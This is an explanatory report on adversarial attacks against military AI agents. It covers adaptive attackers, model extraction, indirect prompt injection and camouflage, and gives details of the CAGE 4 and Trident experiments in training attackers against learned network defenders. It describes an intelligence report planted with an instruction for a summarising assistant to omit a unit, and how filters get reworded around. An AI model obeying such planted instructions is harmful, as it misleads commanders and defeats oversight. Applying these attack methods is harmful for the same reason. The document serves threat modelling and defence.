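# Adversarial threats to AI agents in defence: attackers that adapt, model extraction, prompt injection through content, and camouflage against machine vision

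## What a military AI agent does and where an opponent can reach it

An AI agent is a system in which a model repeatedly observes, decides and acts to achieve a goal, using software tools or physical machinery. Armed forces are developing and fielding such agents to defend computer networks, to read intelligence and prepare options for commanders, and to pick out objects in drone video. An opponent can make an agent fail without breaking into the computer that runs it, by shaping some of the material the agent takes in, such as how an intruder behaves on a network, what a document contains or what a vehicle looks like from the air. The opponent can also copy the model and take time to look for its weaknesses.

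### The agent loop

The US Army wants an AI agent to defend its networks, and its plans for the pilot, Project Griffin, show the parts of an agent clearly. Lawrence (2026) describes the solicitation in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. In the proposed system, sensors across the Army's networks continuously send records to a model, which judges whether the activity is hostile and picks a response. Ordinary security products, such as the antivirus tool Microsoft Defender, carry out the response. The sensors then record the result, and the cycle repeats. Administrators can set how confident the system must be before it takes a given level of action. They can also halt pending autonomous actions within seconds and undo commands already sent.

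An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Engineers may write the policy by hand, or the agent may learn it in training, for example by trial and error in a simulated network. A language-model agent has an unwritten policy that comes from the model's training and from the text the model receives at each step.

Memory and new input both end up in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an offline assistant for image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, simpler than a full agent, whose software assembles each prompt from five layers: standing instructions, up to 15 rules drawn from user feedback, passages retrieved from manuals, up to 100 earlier turns of conversation, and the analyst's question. Only labels and position separate instructions from quoted text. During testing, a reviewer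 complained that a target description should have used numbered lists. The software stored the complaint as a rule and inserted it into later prompts, and within two turns the model had changed its format. This is useful to the analyst, but it also means that one stored sentence can steer the system long after someone typed it.

The remaining part is the interface through which people and other programs ask the agent questions and receive answers. Examples include an analyst's chat window and a connection that lets another program call the model automatically.

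*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a review of testing practice, separates three nested levels: the model, the agent (the model with its memory, tools and control loop) and the deployed system, which adds other agents, the operators and their organisation. The levels matter for security because the damage from a fault depends on what surrounds it. A model that obeys a planted instruction can spoil a summary if it can only write summaries, but it can cause an outage if it has authority to disconnect computers. In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The Griffin design has one where sensor data reach the model and another where the model's command reaches the security tool.

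### What armed forces have fielded, bought or only tested

Griffin is a small pilot, worth $2.6 million in total. The Army announced its two suppliers, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, in October 2026, according to Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Army Cyber Command has also built its own agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said the same month that a task force trains them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm, and has over time let them work inside the Army's part of the Defense Department network, according to Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Humans check the agents' work and retrain them, and Eubank said that all of it currently has a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*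 (2026).

Agents are on a live military network, under supervision, but it is unclear what kind of agents they are. Eubank spoke of training and retraining but did not describe the method. Judging by the public record, defenders that learn a policy by trial and error against a simulated attacker still appear to be at the research stage.

Language-model assistants for intelligence and command are further along, and their main host is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US government. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials who say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. A Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than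 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a congressional subcommittee, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. These figures all come from officials and measure speed and volume. They don't include an error rate or show how the system performs when someone is trying to mislead it.

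GenAI.mil, the department's general platform for commercial language models, has spread even faster. Stanley counted over 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents in May 2026. In June, his office put the figures at over 1.6 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents (CDAO, 2026). Many of these agents probably do modest work, since the examples in Stanley's testimony search the US Code and answer questions about the law of armed conflict. Others handle larger tasks. An officer who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI said that one agent, developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A defence intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) welcomed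 the chance for people to build their own agents, but expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It also promises testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that the programme is at its start, and the launch does not prove that commanders already depend on it. Leaving the final decision to a human does not remove the exposure, because an opponent who can influence the list of options can influence what the commander chooses.

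Vision models have the longest record of the three. According to Stanley, Project Maven began in 2017 because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, and its engineers built models to alert the analysts when an object of interest appeared. A vision model in that role only directs a person's attention, but it becomes part of an agent when its output moves a camera or an aircraft. Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme for semi-autonomous drone swarms, was still in testing in May 2026.

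### Four channels of attack

An intruder on a defended network supplies the agent's input through their own actions. Suppose the agent always isolates a machine after three failed logins. An intruder who notices this can stop at two or, worse, deliberately fail three times on a machine the Army needs so that the agent cuts it off. This kind of attack is hard to guard against because every observation the agent receives is genuine. The weak point is the agent's policy, which an opponent can learn by watching how the agent reacts.

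Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to queries or from captured hardware. To copy a model from its answers, an attacker submits inputs, records the answers, and trains a substitute model to answer in the same way. On a classified network this would take a stolen account or an insider, so capturing hardware may be more realistic for some systems. Stanley describes plans for self-contained computing units, carried on anything from ships to backpacks, that analyse drone footage at the front in places with no connection. The model has to be stored in the unit, so an opponent who captures the unit also captures the model.

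The third channel is the content that an agent reads. In content-borne prompt injection, which researchers usually call indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in documents, web pages, messages or images, and the agent obeys them when it reads them. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct from indirect injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection the attacker is the agent's user, and in indirect injection it is whoever owns or supplies the outside material. For instance, an intelligence report might contain an instruction for any assistant that summarises it to leave out a particular unit. Maven takes in 6 million pages a day, too many for staff to read first, so any screening has to be automatic.

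Adversarial camouflage works through the physical scene, using a pattern, object or surface treatment designed to make a vision model miss or misclassify what is in view. Ordinary camouflage is designed to deceive the human eye, whereas a pattern that defeats a model may look garish to a person. But if the model decides which minutes of video the person watches, the person may never see the pattern.

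All four attacks act on a model that has already been trained. Data poisoning instead injects malicious data during training so that the model learns the wrong patterns, as Arif (2025) explains in *Understanding Adversarial AI*.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who wants to hide a truck from a vision model has white-box access if they have the model's internal parameters, which let them calculate which change to the paint lowers the model's score fastest. An attacker with black-box access sees only the output, such as whether the model marked the truck, and has to find a useful change by trial and error. Many real cases fall between the two. For example, according to Air Force Personnel Center (2026), the Pentagon has said publicly that GenAI.mil offers versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so an opponent knows the model families but not the instructions, tools and filters around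 them.

That opponent can practise on the commercial versions and hope that the attacks transfer, meaning that attacks built on one model also work on another. If 100 paint patterns fool the attacker's substitute model and 30 of those also fool the model on the drone, 30% transferred. Transfer makes even an imperfect copy of a model dangerous, because the attacker can make thousands of failed attempts against the copy, where no defender will see them, and bring only the successful attacks to the battlefield.

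The other distinction is whether the attacker adapts to the defence. A static attacker sends the same planted instructions whatever the defence, while an adaptive attacker who finds that a filter catches a certain phrase will reword it. Any of the four attacks can take either form, and a test that uses only static attacks will make the defence look stronger than it is. Chhabra and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences built specifically to stop indirect prompt injection.

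### How testers count success and failure

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. If testers plant instructions in 200 documents and the agent leaks a file in four cases, the rate is 2%. At that rate, an opponent who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A reported rate should also state the goal, because getting an agent to mention planted text is far easier, and far less harmful, than getting it to send a file.

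Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm. If a network has a million events a day, of which 100 are hostile, a detector that catches 90 of the hostile events has a recall of 90%. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events, that adds 9,999 alarms, and precision falls to about 0.9%.

Official claims do not always make clear whether they concern recall or precision. The Army's principal cyber advisor, Brandon Pugh, has said that the monitoring platform Panoptic Junction detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. If that figure is recall, the platform could still be as useless as the detector just described. Low precision does more harm when an agent acts on its own alarms.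 Reading through false alarms takes a human analyst hours, but an autonomous defender would block legitimate activity thousands of times a day, and an opponent might provoke such errors on purpose.

Precision and recall can also measure how well an agent agrees with experts. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a conceptual command-and-control agent for the Brazilian forces and proposes computing both measures by comparing the agent's recommendations with courses of action that experts have defined. For resistance to attack, it proposes a separate measure, the attack success rate under prompt injection.

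### Where the attacks sit in the NIST and MITRE catalogues

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard vocabulary for this field. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats predictive AI, such as a classifier, separately from generative AI, such as a language model. The main classes of attack on predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Adversarial camouflage is a form of evasion because the attacker changes the input, not the model. Model extraction is classed as a privacy attack because it leaks the model itself. Prompt injection through content appears under generative AI as indirect prompt injection, and MeriTalk's summary of the NIST report attributes it to the lack of separation between the data an application handles and the instructions it follows.

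The opponent who learns a network defender's habits fits the scheme least well. The nearest class is evasion, but a textbook evasion attack alters one input to cause one wrong answer, while an intruder makes a series of moves and the defender responds to each.

ATLAS, a public knowledge base that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, follows the course of an intrusion and groups techniques by purpose, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration. Camouflage corresponds to its technique of evading a model, extraction by query to exfiltration through a model's inference interface, and injection through content to indirect prompt injection. Learning a defender's habits again has only a loose match, in evasion, so a test plan based on either catalogue alone could easily omit it.

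## Deciding which attackers to defend against

No programme can defend an agent against every attack in the catalogues, so designers use a threat model to decide which attackers to plan for, what those attackers could reach and how much harm would follow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, recommends threat modelling when planning to deploy an agent, using up-to-date lists of attacks such as ATLAS. It does not set out a procedure, but ordinary security practice provides one.

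### A fictional headquarters

Headquarters Alder and all figures about it are fictional. It commands a multinational land force near a contested border and runs four AI systems.

- A network-defence agent watches 4,000 computers. It may isolate up to ten workstations an hour on its own authority but needs a person's approval to touch a server.
- An image classifier names the type of vehicle in an aerial photograph and gives a confidence score. Analysts from six partner nations send it images through 300 accounts.
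- An intelligence assistant, built on a commercial language model, reads 20,000 documents a day, including partner reports and public web pages. It can search the archive, draft reports and send messages.
- A reconnaissance drone carries its own detector because jamming often cuts the radio link. The detector steers the camera and selects the frames that the drone sends home. The contractor trained it from the same base model as the image classifier.

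The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Alder goes against that advice in several ways, as real armed forces already do, so its designers need a reason for each power they give an agent.

### The procedure

The designers start by listing what they must protect. For the intelligence assistant, the accuracy of its reports matters as much as the secrecy of the archive, because a false report can send troops to the wrong place even if no files leak. For the network-defence agent, the list includes healthy computers that have to stay connected.

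They then trace every input and output. At Alder, a frame from the drone passes through the detector into the archive, where the assistant reads its label and puts it in a report for the commander. Some inputs are easy to overlook, such as software updates, stored user feedback and the results tools return to a model. Outputs matter too, since the classifier's confidence scores help anyone trying to copy it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision-support systems work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix classified material with commercial and public sources. Each added source gives an opponent another place to plant malicious content.

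The designers then mark the trust boundaries on the map. Alder has one where a public web page enters the assistant's prompt and another where the assistant's output reaches the messaging tool. The second matters because the assistant could become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its own privileges. For example, a partner analyst who isn't allowed to open the archive could ask the assistant to open it for them. Defending only the first boundary therefore isn't enough. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), a peer-reviewed literature review, concludes that weaknesses spread from an agent's perception to its decisions and actions, and that no single defence covers all these layers.

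The next entry is the attacker's knowledge and budget. The budget covers money, time, skilled people, the number of attempts and the equipment the attacker is willing to lose. Designers can overestimate what an opponent knows and can spend. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that hide objects from military AI and found many of them infeasible in the field, because they required too much knowledge of the target and impractical means of delivery. An opponent who holds a copy of the model now has much of that missing knowledge. Skilled labour may also become less scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that AI will ease the shortage of experts, which has been the main limit on what cyber operations achieve. Neither change solves the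 problem of delivery, since someone still has to apply the pattern to the vehicle.

Alder next ranks the consequences on a scale of 1 (a few hours' delay), 2 (a lasting loss of secrecy or capability), 3 (the failure of a military operation) and 4 (a crisis between states). Likelihood has to be judged separately, and the easiest attack often has little to do with machine learning. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports expert views, gathered for a NATO foresight study, on what an adversary would most probably do. The experts listed blinding sensors, feeding systems confusing data, damaging undersea cables and spying in suppliers' laboratories. They also judged people to be more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. An opponent who can bribe a technician at the contractor does not need to copy Alder's classifier by querying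 it repeatedly.

Finally, the designers define a successful attack before testing begins. Otherwise, a team that sees the assistant repeat a planted sentence can decide afterwards that this was harmless. The definition must include the attacker's budget. Suppose an opponent can plant 1,000 documents and Alder will accept a 5% chance that at least one of them works. If the attempts are independent, each can have at most a 1 − 0.95^(1/1000) chance of success, or about 0.005%. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need more than 58,000 attempts with no successes, and even that result would not hold against an adaptive attacker. Testing alone can't show that the system meets such a standard, so the design has to limit what a successful attack can do. The agreed definitions later feed into the assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptable.

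### Assumptions that fail in a war

Threat models for civilian products often assume one attacker with one account. Suppose Alder limits each partner account to 500 images a day. An intelligence service that controls 40 of the 300 accounts can send 20,000 images a day without any account exceeding its limit. This tactic is called distributed querying.

Alder also has to assume, as civilian designers usually do not, that its equipment will be captured: one of its drones will come down intact on the wrong side of the border with the detector on board. Sensitive hardware can also go missing far from any front. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* relays a Politico report that F-35 parts, including a stealth cockpit canopy, went missing after someone diverted them to Hong Kong on their way from Australia to the United States for repair. A drone's computing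 unit, which unlike a canopy contains a model, also has to travel for repair.

A state can also be more patient than a criminal, who usually wants a return soon. It can study Alder's network-defence agent for months with small, harmless-looking probes, then use what it has learned when it launches an offensive. A low rate of successful attacks in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that the agent will withstand an offensive.

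The last assumption, that the attacker has no copy of the system to practise on, may not hold. A former senior US official, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, said the government's internal AI tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". This is one anonymous person's description, but it fits what the Pentagon has said publicly about the models on GenAI.mil.

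These failures can combine. An opponent could copy Alder's classifier through partner accounts, use the copy to find paint patterns that defeat it, and try those patterns on the drone, whose detector comes from the same base model. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* lists similar architecture as one factor that affects whether an attack on one model works on another. A copied classifier could therefore expose the drone, even though the classifier only labels photographs and may look like the least dangerous of the four systems.

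### Alder's threat table

| System | What to protect | Way in | What the attacker knows and can spend | Worst consequence (scale 1 to 4) | Attack counts as successful if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network-defence agent | The planning server; healthy computers | Behaviour on the network | Months of watching the agent react; one stolen account | 3: the headquarters loses its network during an offensive | The intruder reaches the planning server, or the agent isolates 20 healthy machines in a day |
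| Image classifier | The model itself | Partner accounts; the contractor's laboratory | 40 accounts, 20,000 images a day, six months | 2 alone, 3 if the copy helps to defeat the drone | A copy gives the same label as the original on 90% of new test images |
| Intelligence assistant | Secrecy of the archive; accuracy of reports | Any document, page or message it reads | The commercial model family but not Alder's standing instructions; 1,000 planted documents | 4: a false report starts an operation against another state | A planted instruction changes a report's conclusion or sends out an archive file |
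| Reconnaissance drone | Detection of vehicles; the onboard model | The scene below; a captured drone | One intact drone; unlimited practice on a copy | 3: an armoured column arrives unseen | The detector misses a treated vehicle on more than half of the passes where it finds an untreated one |
| Unexplained failure in any of the four | The ability to respond correctly | Unknown | Unknown, and there may be no attacker | 4: Alder blames a state for a software fault | No attack to score; the response fails if staff blame a state before checking the cause, or take over an hour to switch to a fallback |

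The thresholds are choices that a real headquarters would argue about. The designers have to settle that argument before testing starts.

### Consequences beyond the headquarters

Two of the rows reach level 4, a crisis between states. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), sponsored by the UK foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* analyses five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences.

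RAND concludes that the vulnerability of AI systems, even if only perceived, weakens the credibility of UK defence with both adversaries and allies. At Alder, a partner nation that hears a rumour about a stolen classifier might stop sharing images even if the rumour is false. Kunertova recommends that NATO project resilience while keeping its sensitive AI assets opaque to adversaries. That may help with deterrence, but partners will want to see test results before they trust the system, and each partner who sees them could leak them.

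RAND also finds that attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence towards offence. The caution is justified, because Zhang and colleagues found that many object-hiding attacks are infeasible in the field, which is evidence against such a shift, at least for camouflage.

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is also difficult. The victim may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. As the techniques spread to groups outside governments, the number of possible attackers grows.

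The most serious finding concerns entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same command and communications systems. Suppose Alder's network also carried messages for nuclear forces. An opponent who disabled the network-defence agent to cover a land attack could accidentally interrupt those messages, and the other side might read the interruption as preparation for a nuclear strike. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise warns that AI outside nuclear weapon systems can influence nuclear escalation, because it may shorten the time for decisions and its opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting.

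Participants in Kunertova's workshop were less worried about AI itself. They thought states would respond to the target, the physical damage and the casualties, whether or not an attack involved AI. This is compatible with the worry about entanglement, which concerns hitting the wrong target. The participants also accepted that speed and opacity can raise the risk of unintended escalation.

Scenario analysis can show that a chain of events is possible and where someone might break it, but not how likely the chain is. Kunertova ranks future scenarios by plausibility, but the ranking is based on judgement rather than observed frequencies. Alder's designers can use such work to fill in the consequence column, but they would be wrong to derive percentage likelihoods from it.

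### Telling an attack from a malfunction

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the account to CNN, which cited four anonymous sources. According to *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive), an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

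Nobody has reported an attacker in this case. But if an opponent had planted a false cargo record on a public website, the analyst could have received the same answer and commanders the same report. Kunertova notes more generally that complex AI systems produce accidents of their own, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure.

An unexplained failure needs its own row in the table. If Alder mistakes an attack for a malfunction, technicians restart the system and leave the intruder in place. The opposite mistake may lead it to retaliate against a country that did nothing. Staff have to act before they know which kind of failure they are facing, and a table with rows only for attacks has no instructions for that period.

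Forensic checks have the same precision problem as network alarms because faults far outnumber attacks. Suppose Alder records 200 serious errors a year, of which two come from attacks, and a check flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the faults. It will flag about 12 errors a year, fewer than two of which will be attacks. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but far too weak as evidence for an accusation.

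To investigate, staff need the exact input, the model version and a record of each tool call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs, which also prevents a hijacked agent from deleting the record of what it did. They also warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so one normal replay doesn't show that the original input was harmless. Staff should replay the input many times with and without the suspect document and compare the results.

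Meanwhile, the headquarters has to keep working. RAND recommends fallback options, reviews after serious incidents and communication channels with adversaries. For Alder's assistant, the fallback could be a rule that a second analyst must check the original sources before any operation starts on the basis of an AI-assisted report. The rule applies whether an opponent or the model itself caused the error.

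## How an adaptive attacker learns to beat a network defender

Alder's threat table gives an intruder months to watch the network-defence agent react. To find out how much an intruder could learn in that time, researchers use a program as the intruder in a simulated network, where it can attack thousands of times. They call this program the red agent and the automated defender the blue agent. The blue agents in these experiments learned their policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way, and the evidence comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

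### CybORG and CAGE Challenge 4

Much of this research runs on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. CybORG has a simulation mode fast enough for training and an emulation mode that runs on virtual machines (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026, *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*). A working group of the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, has used it to build a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. Researchers now compare most learned defenders on the fourth, CAGE 4.

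CAGE 4 models a military network made up of two deployed networks, one headquarters network and one contractor's network. The attacker starts in the contractor's network, which nobody defends. Each deployed network has an operational zone that the attacker can reach only through a more exposed zone. For each 500-step episode, the simulator draws a new set of machines, with 3 to 10 workstations and 1 to 6 servers in each of eight subnets, or at most 128 machines in total.

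Five blue agents share the defence, and each sees only part of the network. They can examine a machine, remove an intruder's program, restore the machine from a clean image, block traffic or set up a fake service, called a decoy, to lure the attacker. Simulated users work on the network and sometimes set off false alarms. The blue team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Scores are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. According to Rice and colleagues, a team that does nothing scores about −6,593 against the standard attacker. The two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, score about −191 and −131.

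The standard attacker follows a fixed table of probabilities. It records whether it has found each machine, scanned it, entered it as an ordinary user or gained root access, which is full control. It then picks its next action at random, using the table's probabilities for that state. For example, when it has root access to a machine in a subnet it hasn't yet explored, it looks for more machines half the time, disrupts operations a quarter of the time and degrades services a quarter of the time.

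Scripted attackers can waste effort. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) followed two leading defenders from an earlier competition, CAGE 2, move by move. About 40% to 45% of the attackers' attempts to gain higher privileges took place on machines where they already had them. The defenders had poor habits too. The winning entry spent about 56% of its actions on removing intruders, but fewer than 1 in 200 of those removals were on a machine where removal could work. A defender with such habits can still win a competition if the attacker never exploits them.

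### Best response and worst case

Let π be the blue policy, ρ the red policy, and J(π, ρ) the total reward that the blue team can expect in an episode when the two meet. Ordinary training holds the attacker fixed at one policy, ρ₀, and pursues this objective:

- max over π of J(π, ρ₀)

Game theorists call the solution a best response to ρ₀. Training usually only approximates it. The objective does not reward handling moves that ρ₀ never makes, so the blue policy may respond badly to them without losing any reward in training.

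A robust defender has to do well against the attacker that hurts it most. The designer states a set R of possible red policies and pursues a different objective:

- max over π of [min over ρ in R of J(π, ρ)]

The inner minimum measures a policy's robustness as the defender's return against the worst attacker in the set R. Adding attackers to R can lower this minimum but never raise it. The return against any attacker in R that testers find is an upper limit on the minimum, because the worst attacker must be at least that bad for the defender. A search for attackers can therefore prove that a defender is weak, but it can also miss strong attackers, so finding none doesn't prove that the defender is robust.

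KEEP shows how much depends on the choice of R. Rice and colleagues ran it against the standard attacker and eight hand-written variants, and its worst score was −206. Seven of the eight variants did less harm than the standard attacker, so an unfamiliar attacker isn't necessarily dangerous. But the same defender scored −1,116 against a tenth attacker, which they had written to cause more disruption. A claim that the defender is robust therefore means little unless it names the attackers.

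Researchers had found the same weakness in games, where a program that plays very well against ordinary opponents can still lose to one trained specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against fixed opponents in contests between simulated humanoid robots. The attackers won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated, which disrupted opponents that had learned by playing against themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues later attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and won more than 97% of games by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network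 architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

### How Trident trains an attacker

*TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to network defence. Its system, Trident, uses language models to write attack strategies and improves the strategies by running them against a defender whose policy stays fixed. Training repeats five steps.

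1. The log summariser condenses the record of an earlier attack. A CAGE 4 record runs to about 111,000 characters on average, so a program keeps every success, such as a captured machine, along with a random sample of the failures. A language model then turns this into a short summary.
2. The planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and writes a strategy for a whole attack. This is the only part of Trident that learns.
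3. The coder, another language model, turns the strategy into a program. It has up to three attempts to get the program running, so that the planner doesn't lose reward over small coding errors. In CAGE 4 the program modifies the standard attacker in only three places: the table of probabilities, the priority it gives to different machines, and the way it processes what it observes.
4. The simulator runs the program against the defender for a full episode. Trident reads the log and awards points for scans, captured machines and disruption. It deducts points for failed or invalid actions, and deducts far more if the program tries to read information that an attacker could not see, such as which machines are decoys.
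5. The update compares eight strategies that the planner wrote from the same summary. Each strategy i receives an advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If the group averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 4, a strategy that earned 16 has an advantage of 1.5. Training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far each update can move the planner.

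The rewards in step 4 are based on the attacker's own progress and don't include the defender's score. In CAGE 4, the defender's score still tended to fall as the attacker's reward rose, with a correlation between −0.87 and −0.94 depending on the defender. Rewarding the attacker for its progress was therefore a good way to train it to lower the defender's score.

Trident adapts between attacks. The program it writes can contain conditions, such as giving up on a machine after several failures, but the planner doesn't rewrite the program during an attack. Trident has only black-box access to the defender, but it gets very many attempts. The reported CAGE 4 attackers each had 150 updates, with two summaries per update and eight strategies per summary, for a total of 2,400 complete attacks on the same defender.

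### What the trained attackers achieved

Masukawa and colleagues tested four CAGE 4 defenders. The first is a retrained version of KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of connected machines. The second and third are versions of H-MARL, which divides the defence into subtasks such as investigation and recovery. A coordinator chooses between the subtasks, using expert rules in one version and a learned policy in the other. In the fourth, MARL, each blue agent learns separately, using its own observations. The comparison also includes an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker, which uses no language model and learns to choose one action at a time.

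| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Against the ordinary learning attacker | Against Trident | Loss relative to the standard attacker, under Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP design, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

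Trident worsened the scores of the four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%, compared with 36% for the ordinary learning attacker. The ordinary attacker had over three times as much practice in the simulator, so a lack of practice is unlikely to explain the gap.

The percentages exaggerate some differences because they divide the loss by a starting score that may be close to zero. H-MARL Expert lost 717 points and the second version of H-MARL lost 1,301, yet the percentage is far larger for H-MARL Expert because it started from a better score. The 36% average also combines opposite results. The ordinary attacker hurt three defenders by 71% on average, but did much less harm to the second version of H-MARL than the standard scripted attacker had done. It probably trained badly, since it trained against that defender and still did worse than a script, so the 36% reflects this implementation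 more than reinforcement learning in general.

The defenders still did much better than no defence. Their worst score under Trident was −2,242, while a team that does nothing scores −6,593 even against the weaker standard attacker.

The last row comes from a different simulator, CyberWheel, with a network of 15 machines and attack techniques taken from a MITRE catalogue. Its defender earns points when the attacker wastes effort on decoys, so its score starts positive. Trident removed more than 99% of that score. The ordinary learning attacker did slightly better, pushing the score below zero. In this simulator, then, an attacker needed practice against the defender but not a language model.

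Much of the CyberWheel result depends on avoiding decoys. The standard attacker there tries servers in the order it finds them and is fooled by the decoys. One of Trident's programs instead counts failed attempts on each machine and abandons it after too many. Decoys can be very effective against a naive attacker. In CAGE 2, Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly.

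Trident learned to recognise likely decoys from their behaviour, but Masukawa and colleagues had put a penalty for touching decoys into its reward. Their description of this avoidance as something Trident discovered autonomously is therefore only partly true. Without the penalty, the attacker collected points by hitting decoys repeatedly, and the defender's score rose along with its own.

### Does the attacker need to adapt?

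Trident trained a separate attacker for each defender, with unrestricted access to that defender throughout training. The damage may not have come from adaptation, because these attackers also differed from the standard one in simpler ways. Any attacker that used its time more harmfully than the standard one might have done as much damage.

Rice and colleagues tested this in an audit that is mainly about how CAGE 4 scores defenders. They wrote Wrecker, the attacker that drove KEEP's score down to −1,116. Wrecker has the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities, using no search and no language model. It moves towards root access faster and then spends much less time exploring. On a machine it fully controls in an unexplored subnet, it looks for more machines 5% of the time, compared with the standard attacker's 50%, and otherwise disrupts operations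 or degrades services. When choosing targets, it also gives 64% of the weight to machines where it already has root access.

Wrecker, a fixed, hand-written attacker, did at least as much damage against H-MARL Expert as Trident, which had practised 2,400 times. The defender scored −843 against Wrecker and −850 against Trident, but the −843 was a lucky result. Over six runs with different random choices by the defender's policy, its average score against Wrecker was −883.

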